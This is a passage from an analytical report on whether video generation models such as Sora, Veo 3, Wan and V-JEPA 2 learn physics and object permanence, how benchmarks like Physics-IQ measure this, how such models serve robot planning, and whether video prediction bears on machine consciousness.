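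For practical purposes such as testing robots, it may not matter whether a model could have learned to keep track of unseen objects from prediction alone. *Mem-World* (2026) used a video model with memory to predict how well robots would perform. The robots' success rates in the simulation had a correlation of 0.97 with their success rates in the real world, compared with 0.85 for a system with a simpler memory.

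To find out, researchers could train two copies of one model on equal amounts of video, one on ordinary footage and the other on scenes designed around hidden objects. They could then test both on the same film of real containers, including some that someone had emptied. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that short tests can hide failures of memory, so the delays would be longer than the context window. If only the second copy succeeded, the choice of footage would be the likely reason. If the first copy caught up after training on more ordinary video, that would be much better evidence for OpenAI's claim than any results so far.

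## Whether predicting video amounts to understanding

People who disagree about whether video models understand the world often agree on what the models can do but differ on what understanding requires. A demanding but reasonable standard would require a model to predict correctly in unfamiliar conditions and to predict what would happen if someone changed the scene. It might also require that a robot be able to plan with the model. Researchers have tested all three, with mixed results.

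### What the main positions claim

In its 2024 report, OpenAI called further scaling of video models "a promising path" towards simulators of the physical and digital world. It also presented Sora as a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world", which it considers an important milestone towards artificial general intelligence. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning behind such claims in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* According to this reasoning, which extends the argument about hidden objects to physics in general, a model can't predict the next frame of a falling cup, for example, unless it has learned that things fall.

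Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that video models are becoming general-purpose models for vision, as language models did for text. This claim is related to OpenAI's but slightly different, because a network could handle hundreds of visual tasks without simulating the world accurately.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company developed V-JEPA, suggested in a 2022 paper that people and animals learn much more efficiently than machines because they build internal models of how the world works. He agrees that machines should learn such models by prediction, but thinks they should predict abstract features rather than pixels. When OpenAI announced Sora, he added that a scene has many plausible continuations and a generator needs to produce only one. A realistic clip is therefore poor evidence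 that the system could predict the consequences of a particular action.

That is a good objection to relying on clips, but it is less convincing as an argument that pixel generators can't learn physics. To draw a ball in the right place, a model must somehow compute where the ball should be. The results so far don't clearly favour either approach. V-JEPA did much better than a pixel predictor on the original IntPhys, but V-JEPA 2's predictor usually lost track of a hidden ball within about half a second.

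The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, he argues that Sora has learned only how images change, not how the world works. A physics engine, by contrast, keeps track of the objects themselves.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (2024) that Sora does not run a simulation in the traditional sense, but that it may still represent some physical properties, and that its behaviour alone can't settle the question. This seems right. Sora removes noise from a whole clip at once, whereas a traditional simulation calculates each state of the scene from the one before. But a system can represent a ball's direction without keeping a list of objects, and Kneifl and colleagues' experiments on rolling balls suggest that some generators do.

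### Results in unfamiliar conditions

A model that has learned a physical law should be able to apply it to cases unlike its training examples. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a two-dimensional simulation of moving and colliding objects. The simulation followed classical mechanics exactly, so the researchers knew the correct continuation of every clip. They also controlled which situations the training clips contained.

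Diffusion models trained on these clips predicted motion almost perfectly within the range of the training examples. They improved on new combinations of familiar elements as training was scaled up. They failed outside the training range, and scaling did not fix this. They tended to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour had the most influence on which example they imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. Colour plays no part in the laws of motion, so this is strong evidence that the models had not learned those laws.

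It is weaker evidence about commercial generators, which train on far more varied footage. With enough examples, a model might rarely be given a situation unlike those in its training data. It would then predict well in practice, but for a different reason than OpenAI's argument suggests.

Motamed and colleagues tested commercial and research models on film of real experiments, in a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each and from three angles. A model receives either a single frame or up to three seconds of film, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. Software then marks where the picture changes and compares the generated video with the real one:

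overlap = area with movement in both videos / area with movement in either video

The benchmark also measures whether movement happens at the right time, how much movement there is, and how closely the pixels match. Even two films of the same experiment have an average overlap of only 0.678, because real objects never move exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore set the score of a repeated experiment at 100. They also showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. If a model's videos looked perfectly real, Gemini would pick correctly only 50% of the time.

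| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Generated videos Gemini identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos looked the most real but had the lowest score of all eight versions tested. Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism doesn't imply physical understanding. They are right, but their stronger claim that the two are unrelated has less support. With only eight data points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Sora also scored lower because it often cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still. A cut changes most of the picture, so a model could score badly even if it had learned a good deal of physics. Motamed and colleagues acknowledge that Sora's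 score would probably rise substantially without the cuts.

In a later audit, *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) judged the descriptions unclear for 69 of the 198 test videos and found movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original description didn't indicate the ball's speed, which nobody can tell from a single frame. HunyuanVideo 1.5 generated a ball that stopped, which is a possible outcome but earned a lower score. The new description states that the ball hits the duck. This makes the question fairer but gives away part of the answer.

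Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer generators with the corrected descriptions, reference videos and scoring. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. Sora 2 gained the most, partly because the new descriptions reduced unwanted camera movement, but came only fifth. It also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A model's place in such a ranking can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt or the date of the test, as well as on what it has learned about physics.

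Newer generators get almost perfect marks on a different kind of test, WorldModelBench, which checks for five kinds of physical violation, such as objects passing through each other. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives scores out of 5 of 4.80 for Veo 3, 4.84 for Sora 2 and 5.00 for Kling 2.6. But Kling scored only 1.59 out of 3 for following instructions, compared with 2.52 for Veo 3. Kling may have got full marks for physics because little happens in its videos, so there is less that can go wrong. Avoiding obvious violations is also much easier than predicting what a particular row of dominoes will do.

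*WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests more than physics. Its 436 cases cover four kinds of reasoning, including logic, and it checks both the process a video shows and the result. Closed commercial models did about twice as well as open ones. The open models fell short mostly in how events unfolded, and much less in how the scene looked. Logic was among the hardest areas for all the models. These results suggest that video models can improve at such tasks, but they don't show whether the better models learned general rules or trained on more examples.

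The best case for general ability comes from Wiedemer and colleagues, who generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. They gave the models an image and an instruction, with no extra training. Veo 3 could outline the edges of objects, colour in separate animals, complete symmetrical patterns and show some objects floating and others sinking. In one quantitative test, the models had to extract all the animals from a picture and line them up. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 produced the right number for up to 93% of the pictures, while Veo 2 performed at about chance.

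This is an impressive range for one model, but a model can be familiar with a task it wasn't trained for, since video from the web probably includes animated puzzles and demonstrations of image editing. Veo 3 separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suspect this is because green screens are common in video production. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape, both models did worse than guessing, which points to a systematic mistake and not just an unreliable skill.

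### Answers about interventions

Another test of understanding is whether a model can predict the effect of changing one thing. If a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, the dominoes beyond it should stay up, but they should fall if someone removes the duck. A model that has only learned what falling dominoes look like may predict that the whole row falls in both cases.

Physics-IQ includes both versions of this scene, and another pair in which either a kettlebell or a piece of paper lands on a pillow. But it scores each video against its own film, so the average score doesn't show how often a model gets the difference right. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark for driving and robotics around that difference. They argue that these uses depend on whether a model's output changes when its input changes, not on whether a single video looks right.

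The text prompt can give away the answer, as it can with hidden objects. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall from a tree only because the prompt describes the fall. A better prompt would mention that someone cuts the stem and leave the model to infer what follows. Rädsch and colleagues apply this principle by asking for prompts that specify the setup and the cause but not how the event unfolds.

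Sceptics also argue, more generally, that a model that only watches video can't easily distinguish causes from coincidences, because it can't try things out. Motamed and colleagues describe this argument without endorsing it. In ordinary footage, for instance, open umbrellas and rain usually appear together, so a model might learn to add rain whenever someone opens an umbrella, even though people open umbrellas because it is raining.

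Videos of people acting on objects, such as children pushing cups off tables, are evidence about what those actions do, even for a system that has never pushed anything. The evidence is imperfect because people choose when to act based on the situation. Someone filming a trick may push only plastic cups, for example, and a model could wrongly learn that cups don't break. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether passively observed video is enough, or whether a system also needs to interact with the world or have some physical knowledge built in.

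### Use in planning

If a model's predictions are good enough to guide the choice of actions, it has learned something about what those actions do. The test by Wiedemer and colleagues that comes closest to planning is a maze in which Veo 3 has to move a red circle to a green one without crossing the walls. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

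The success rate for a single attempt must be lower than the 78% over ten. If every maze were equally hard, 14% per attempt would be enough, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. A program that checked each path could pick out the successful one, but then the program would be doing part of the planning. A language model also rewrites the user's prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved some of the Sudoku puzzles. For the mazes, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the path from the picture alone, so Veo probably solved those itself.

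Assran and colleagues tested planning with real robots. They kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, along with a record of how the arm moved. Given the current picture and a proposed series of movements, the new predictor estimates the features of the picture that would result. The planning software receives a picture of the goal and looks for the movements that minimise

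‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *E*(*x*)) − *E*(*g*)‖₁

where *x* is the current picture, *g* is the goal picture, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the movements, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the new predictor. The robot makes the first movement, takes another picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues used this method on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The robots picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. Planning took about 16 seconds per movement. With a version of Cosmos, it took about four minutes, and the robot was less successful at moving objects. These results support LeCun's view that predicting features is a more practical basis for action, though a faster generator might change the comparison.

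The robot result is also better evidence about interventions than any of the generated clips, because the software compares the predicted effects of movements the robot has not yet made. It counts against a strong version of the sceptics' argument too, since the encoder learned entirely from passive video. The system did need some footage with recorded actions, but far less than ordinary video.

However, the plans were short. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate stages, so the system did not have to work out the order of the steps. The camera also kept the workspace in view. A robot can succeed at this task even if its predictor stops representing a cup as soon as someone puts a box over it.

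### Do physical errors show a lack of understanding?

In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, Marcus infers what Sora lacks from the mistakes it makes. He writes that stable representations of lasting objects are the most central part of any model of the world, and he doubts that a system that can't handle object permanence at all deserves to be called a world model.

The conditional is reasonable, but the argument depends heavily on the words "at all". Video models often bring objects back correctly and sometimes lose them. We can conclude from this that they understand nothing only if we assume that anything with understanding doesn't make such errors.

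People are a useful check on this assumption, because the same person can get a physical question wrong in one form and right in another. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it came out. The ball would travel in a straight line, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Mary Kaiser and colleagues later found that people were better at recognising the correct path when they saw it as an animation.

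On IntPhys's matched pairs with a hidden violation, people made far more mistakes than V-JEPA. They presumably missed details, got bored or misread the animation, so their mistakes don't show that they have less object permanence than V-JEPA.

So an error doesn't show that a model understands nothing. *World Models* says that current generators do not enforce physical laws "as hard constraints", but this isn't a strong criticism, because people don't either. An error may also have a cause other than a lack of physical knowledge, such as the missing information about the tennis ball's speed.

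The kind of error still matters. McCloskey's students were wrong about the ball's path, but they did not expect it to vanish or turn into two balls. Video generators do make errors like that. In one Physics-IQ scene, a burning match goes into a glass of water and should go out. In Runway Gen 3's version, a candle appears as soon as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Motamed and colleagues see some understanding in this, because a candle at least fits with a match. A simpler explanation is that matches and candles often appear together in video. Kang and colleagues' experiment is more informative than any single error, because the errors it found followed a pattern that suggested how the models made their predictions.

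### Does good prediction show understanding?

Inferring understanding from accurate prediction also has problems. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but it did not rely on Newton's laws when it learned a related task. Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that models can learn physics through prediction, but they accept that successful prediction "does not guarantee successful understanding".

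Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on Veo 3's abilities, because a better prompt might bring out more. Prompts can have a large effect. On random symmetrical patterns, the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points. But this argument applies only to what Veo 3 can produce. The model may produce a correct video by using a shortcut, so the share of correct videos could overstate how much it understands even while understating how many tasks it can do.

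Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos worked on both the original Physics-IQ paper and the study of Veo 3, so researchers don't divide neatly into optimists and sceptics. The two papers' conclusions are compatible, since a model can be useful for many visual tasks and still be poor at predicting the outcome of an unusual experiment.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a system with an internal world model would fall short of human-level understanding. They define a world model as representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

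Their main example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is an imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. A wave of falling dominoes then runs down one track if the machine finds a divisor and another if it doesn't. A system with a perfect model of the dominoes could predict every fall. Asked why a certain domino on the divisor track never fell, it could answer that none of its neighbours fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but a record of standing and fallen dominoes contains nothing about primes.

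Gupta and Pruthi make similar points about mathematics and physics. Someone can check that each line of a proof follows from the last without understanding why the proof takes that approach. A person could picture electrons jumping between orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any abstract idea to a world model whenever they need it, the theory can explain every case and so explains very little. Their objection is fair for explanations made up afterwards, but weaker if researchers specify the idea in advance. They could train a network on videos of the domino machine, look for a representation of whether the number is prime, and check whether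 changing that representation sends the wave down the other track. If it did not, the hypothesis would have failed. A network that had learned about primes might also predict the last domino without following all the others, so good prediction and deeper understanding could sometimes go together.

Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems can't understand the world, and they exclude products that companies merely call world models. Their standard for understanding is higher than the question of hidden objects requires. A toddler who looks for a toy under a cloth understands that the toy is there, even though the toddler couldn't explain why objects continue to exist or why anyone would need a theory about it. A video model could meet that lower standard without understanding what the dominoes were calculating.

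## Whether predicting video is a step towards consciousness

Knowing where a toy is differs from experiencing the toy, and a system might do either without the other. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) says that a system is having a conscious experience when there is "something it is like" for it to be the subject of that experience, a phrase taken from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. An itch is conscious in this sense, although it involves no understanding. Unconscious processing can also be quite sophisticated. If an experimenter flashes a picture and immediately covers it with another, people have no experience of the first picture, but it can still help them identify something else more quickly. A video model could therefore pass every test of understanding without having any experience.

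Few authors seem to have asked whether video models in particular are conscious. The philosophical paper *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model* (2024) discusses whether the two systems have learned a complete model of the real world, not whether they are conscious. *World Models* asks whether video generators learn physical laws or produce "visually plausible hallucinations", meaning incorrect images rather than experiences. Butlin and colleagues' case studies include language models, a virtual rodent and a language model that controls robots, but no video generators.

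In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers makes an argument about language models that also applies to video. Many theories of consciousness require a world model, and a system that became good enough at reducing its prediction errors might well develop one. If so, video prediction could meet one requirement for consciousness. That alone wouldn't make a system conscious, so it matters what else each theory requires.

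### What the theories require besides prediction

Predictive processing, a theory developed by the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, among others, holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Each level of the brain's model predicts activity at the level below, which sends back the errors that the brain uses to correct the model. In this theory, the brain can also reduce errors by moving the body.

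Predictive processing doesn't explain why only some of the brain's predictions become experiences, or which other systems have experiences. Seth and Hohwy accept this, and call it a theory *for* consciousness rather than a theory *of* it. Explaining consciousness therefore requires further conditions. Hohwy, for example, proposed that information becomes available throughout the brain when perception settles on the most probable interpretation of a scene and makes it a basis for action. Rorot (2021) reviews such proposals in *Bayesian theories of consciousness* and concludes that consciousness requires at least a sufficiently complex model that also keeps track of precision, meaning how reliable its signals are. V-JEPA 2's predictor gives one set of features for each hidden block, with no estimate of how reliable they are.

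The theory most directly connected to hidden objects comes from Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*. They propose that the function of consciousness is to generate representations of things that may be absent from current sensory input. One piece of evidence comes from experiments in which people learn to blink at a tone that is paired with a puff of air to the eye. If the tone and the puff overlap, people learn this whether or not they notice the connection. If there is a gap between them, it seems that only people who notice the connection learn to blink. Kanai and colleagues also cite a patient, DF, who could not report the angle of a slot but could post a letter through it. She failed when she had to wait a few seconds in the dark first, although they note that a later study questions this result.

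This theory concerns representations of things like a coin in a closed hand. In its weak version, the ability to do tasks that depend on such representations is an indicator of consciousness. In its strong version, any system that generates them is conscious, even a simple one. Kanai and colleagues accept that this might include a variational autoencoder, a network with one part that compresses pictures and another that reconstructs them from the compressed version.

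The last step in Wan is an expansion of this kind. The strong version therefore seems to imply that Wan is conscious whenever it makes a clip, even one in which the coin vanishes. V-JEPA 2 would be a weaker candidate, because it never turns its features back into anything like sensory data. But Kanai and colleagues also say that an agent learns the relevant models by interacting with its environment. Neither Wan nor ordinary autoencoders learn that way, so it is unclear which systems the strong version covers.

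Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, accepts that most conscious experience requires information generation but denies that information generation is enough. Certain tasks that seem to require consciousness in people also require information generation, but this could be true even if many systems generate information without being conscious. I think Wiese is right, and the claim that information generation is enough for consciousness needs evidence that experiments on people can't easily provide.

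Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed a theory of consciousness in 2025 called the beautiful loop. Laukkonen explains its three conditions in *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*. First, the system must build a unified model of reality. Second, possible interpretations of its input must compete, and only those that are reliable and consistent with the rest of the model can enter the model. Third, the model must feed back into the process that creates it, so that the model comes to contain itself. This requires an extra layer that tracks how much weight the system gives to signals at every other level.

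Some video models have simpler loops. An autoregressive generator takes in the frames it has just made, and V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the output of a copy of its own encoder. But these loops carry information about the video, not about how the model works or how confident it is, so they don't meet the third condition. Laukkonen suspects that keeping track of themselves in this way gives people a flexibility that current AI lacks. He doesn't think anyone could put a transformer in a body and expect it to work things out as a baby would.

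Yann LeCun's speculation about consciousness also involves more than a world model. LeCun (2022) proposed a design for autonomous machines that includes a configurable world model, and VentureBeat quotes his hypothesis that people and animals have only "one world model engine". In remarks reposted on a forum under the title *Yann LeCun on GI and much ballyhooed "consciousness"*, he links this idea to "the illusion of consciousness". He argues that because the same engine has to simulate wind and water when we sail and wood when we build a table, the brain needs another module, the configurator, to set goals, adjust the engine and direct perception to what matters. He speculates that this arrangement causes the illusion.

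If LeCun is right, better prediction alone would not produce consciousness. A brain with a separate world model for every activity might predict just as well and not need a configurator. V-JEPA 2 has no configurator either, since researchers set its goals in the robot experiments. LeCun's word "illusion" also leaves it unclear whether he wants to explain experience or deny that it exists.

### Why a good predictor might have no experience

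The experiments with the tone and the puff of air are also evidence against a close link between prediction and consciousness. When the tone and the puff overlap, people can learn to blink in anticipation, a simple kind of prediction, without noticing that the tone predicts the puff. If predictive processing is correct, unconscious prediction must also be very common, because perception depends on a lot of processing that people never experience.

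Kanai and colleagues acknowledge studies in which attention, working memory and executive control occurred without awareness. The working memory results are a problem for their theory because they think one function of consciousness is to retain information after its source has gone. They could reply that consciousness is needed only to use the information flexibly. But then a video model would have to use its record of a hidden coin flexibly, not merely have one.

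Seth raised a more fundamental objection in 2025, arguing that consciousness may depend on being alive. In his account, the brain's most basic predictions are about the body, including its temperature and heartbeat, and they help keep it alive. Wan has no body to regulate, and wrongly predicting where a ball will appear has no consequences for it. Seth also doubts that what a brain does can be separated from the living cells that do it. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulation of a brain might likewise not produce experience.

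This argument is hard to test because every system that we confidently consider conscious is alive. These systems also share neurons, bodies and an evolutionary history, so we can't tell which of these features matters. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that if consciousness requires functions more like those of biology, conscious AI may need new kinds of hardware. In that case, improving a video model's predictions on existing computers would not bring it closer to consciousness.

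Integrated information theory also makes the program less important than the machine that runs it. In *Integrated information theory*, Tononi (2015) starts from what he considers the essential properties of experience and infers what a physical system must be like to have them. The theory concerns how the parts of the system affect each other. According to Butlin and colleagues, its proponents think digital computers are unlikely to be conscious, whatever programs they run. But in his overview *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that the theory could imply that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. Even if that is correct, video prediction would have no special role, and a computer running Wan might be no more conscious than the same computer running a payroll program.

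### Two video models and a list of indicators

Butlin and colleagues propose a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without first deciding which theory of it is right. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. They derive 14 indicators from several theories. A system with more of these indicators is more likely to be conscious, but no number of them is a threshold. A later journal paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also uses indicators to inform estimates of how likely a system is to be conscious.

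They prefer this method to tests of behaviour because AI systems can learn to imitate people while working very differently. For example, a video generator can make a convincing clip of someone crying in pain, but the clip is not evidence that the generator is in pain. Language models can be more misleading because they make claims about themselves, and as Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* points out, it is hard to rule out that they are copying human text.

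The table applies six of the ideas behind the indicators to Wan, a diffusion generator, and V-JEPA 2, a latent predictor. The criteria come from Butlin and colleagues. The judgements are this report's inferences from the models' designs and from experiments on them, and others could reasonably disagree with several.

| | Wan | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | No | No |
| Recurrence | Arguably | No |
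| Organised scene representation | Partly | Partly |
| Global workspace | No | No |
| Reality monitoring | No | No |
| Agency | No | Not alone, but partly as part of a robot system |

In predictive coding, higher levels keep sending predictions down and receiving errors back during perception. A model trained to predict video doesn't necessarily do this. With Wan and V-JEPA 2, the training software calculates the errors and uses them to adjust the network, and this stops when training ends. The forum post *Predictive Processing* suggests a link between consciousness and training for this reason. But the same reasoning would apply to any network that learns from its prediction errors, including one that forecasts electricity demand.

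**Recurrence.** Recurrent processing theory holds that conscious vision requires signals to return from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. Butlin and colleagues also count a network without physical loops as recurrent if it applies the same operations repeatedly. Wan does this when it removes noise, starting each step from the previous step's result. But the indicator is about processing input, and Wan uses these steps to construct an output. V-JEPA 2's encoder processes each clip in a single pass through a series of different layers.

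**Organised scene representation.** The same theory distinguishes extracting features, which people can do unconsciously, from organising a scene into objects with positions relative to each other. Kneifl and colleagues found that Wan holds information about a ball's motion at the ball's location, and Xie and Alanwar could read the contents of a closed box from V-JEPA 2's encoder. These results suggest some organisation by object. But reading one fact about one ball doesn't show that a model represents a whole scene, and V-JEPA 2's predictor usually predicted an empty box.

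**Global workspace.** In global workspace theory, specialised modules compete to put information into a shared space with limited capacity, which makes it available to all of them. Wan and V-JEPA 2 share information widely between patches, but the patches don't compete for limited space. Genie 4 is slightly closer to the theory when it works with Gemini, because the two are separate systems and the captions passed between them can carry only limited information. However, the captions go to one video model rather than to many modules, and the similarity would come from how Google combined the systems, not from video prediction.

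**Reality monitoring.** According to this theory, a perception is conscious when a monitoring mechanism identifies it as reliable and not as noise or imagination. Wan's task is to separate video from noise, but it does this to invent a scene and doesn't judge whether the scene is real. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau suggested that generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, may come closer to this kind of monitoring. V-JEPA 2's prediction error could serve as a signal of unreliability, but in the tests of surprise, researchers calculated and used it, not the model. Lau's theory also requires the monitor to feed into a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions, which neither Wan nor V-JEPA 2 has.

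**Agency.** *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes Butlin and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that "pursue goals through interaction with an environment". Neither model does this on its own, but the robot system built around V-JEPA 2 does pursue goals. Its use of predictions about its own movements is also close to Butlin and colleagues' indicator for embodiment. The system doesn't meet their fuller indicator for agency because it doesn't learn from feedback as it works or balance competing goals.

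To turn such judgements into a probability, Butlin and colleagues would also consider how good the evidence for each theory is and how likely computational functionalism is to be true. Suppose someone thinks functionalism has a 50% chance of being true, recurrent processing theory has a 20% chance if functionalism is true, and Wan has a 10% chance of having the right kind of processing if both are true. The probability that Wan is conscious for this reason would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. These numbers are arbitrary, and other people could defend much higher or lower ones, so the method is more useful for comparing systems than for calculating a probability for any one of them.

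Neither model stands out from the systems that Butlin and colleagues examined in 2023. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), none of those systems had more than a few of the indicators. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends the method to theories that the original list leaves out, including those based on causal structure, whole organisms or particular physical materials. Wan and V-JEPA 2 would probably do worse on those theories, since they have no metabolism and run on ordinary computer chips.

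### What object permanence would add

Current models show only weak object permanence. If a future version of Wan kept an accurate internal record of every hidden object and used it to generate video, the clearest improvement would be in organised scene representation, because the model would represent a coin as inside a hand even when only the hand was visible. It would also do better on Kanai and colleagues' weak version. The record would not give it a global workspace, a reality monitor or any goals.

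People also keep track of many hidden things without experiencing them. Butlin and colleagues use stored memories as an example of something unconscious, since someone can remember a childhood address for years while hardly ever thinking of it. Similarly, someone who knows there are keys in a drawer still knows it during dreamless sleep. So even in a person, a lasting record of an object is not enough for a conscious experience of it.

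Ordinary software can keep such a record too. The program in WorldRuler, for example, keeps track of gates that are out of view. It has better object permanence than the video generator it controls, but few people would think it was conscious. So object permanence in a video model could be evidence of consciousness only because of how the model achieved it.

A model that represents both a visible coin and a hidden one has to distinguish between them, or it might draw the hidden coin on the back of the hand. It could do this by marking some objects as currently visible and others as remembered. That would be a small step towards reality monitoring, which distinguishes perception from other kinds of internal activity. Researchers could look for such a marker with probes and change it to see whether the hidden coin appeared in the picture. Even a successful experiment would not show that the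 model had the wider system for beliefs and decisions that Lau's theory requires.

### The comparison with infants

Human infants develop object permanence and have experiences, so someone might argue that a machine that develops object permanence is on its way to having experiences too. The argument has some appeal, especially if the machine learns mostly by watching, but it has several problems.

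Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) write in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that it remains uncertain when consciousness arises in human development. Object permanence appears at about five months in Baillargeon and colleagues' drawbridge test, but at about nine months in Piaget's cloth test. A newborn crying from hunger probably already feels something. If so, experience doesn't depend on object permanence, even though older infants have both.

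Even if they did appear together, one need not cause or require the other. An infant's brain, body and behaviour all change rapidly in the first year, and any of these changes could contribute to both. Wiese's objection to Kanai and colleagues also applies here, because two things can occur together in people without occurring together in every system.

There are also good reasons besides object permanence to think infants are conscious. They are closely related to conscious adults and have similar brains and bodies. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about animals, whose biological relatedness to humans and complex behaviour already provide some evidence of consciousness. Video models lack this biological evidence, so the case for their consciousness would have to rely much more on object permanence than the case for infants does.

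Machines can also acquire object permanence without nearly everything else that develops in an infant. Xie and Alanwar's brief training on animated boxes, for example, taught V-JEPA 2's predictor to treat a ball as staying inside a moving box. It is much more likely that the model learned something narrow about balls and boxes than that it became a much better candidate for consciousness, as it should have if the comparison with infants were sound. The training gave it no body, goals or model of itself, and the skill may not extend far beyond the animations.
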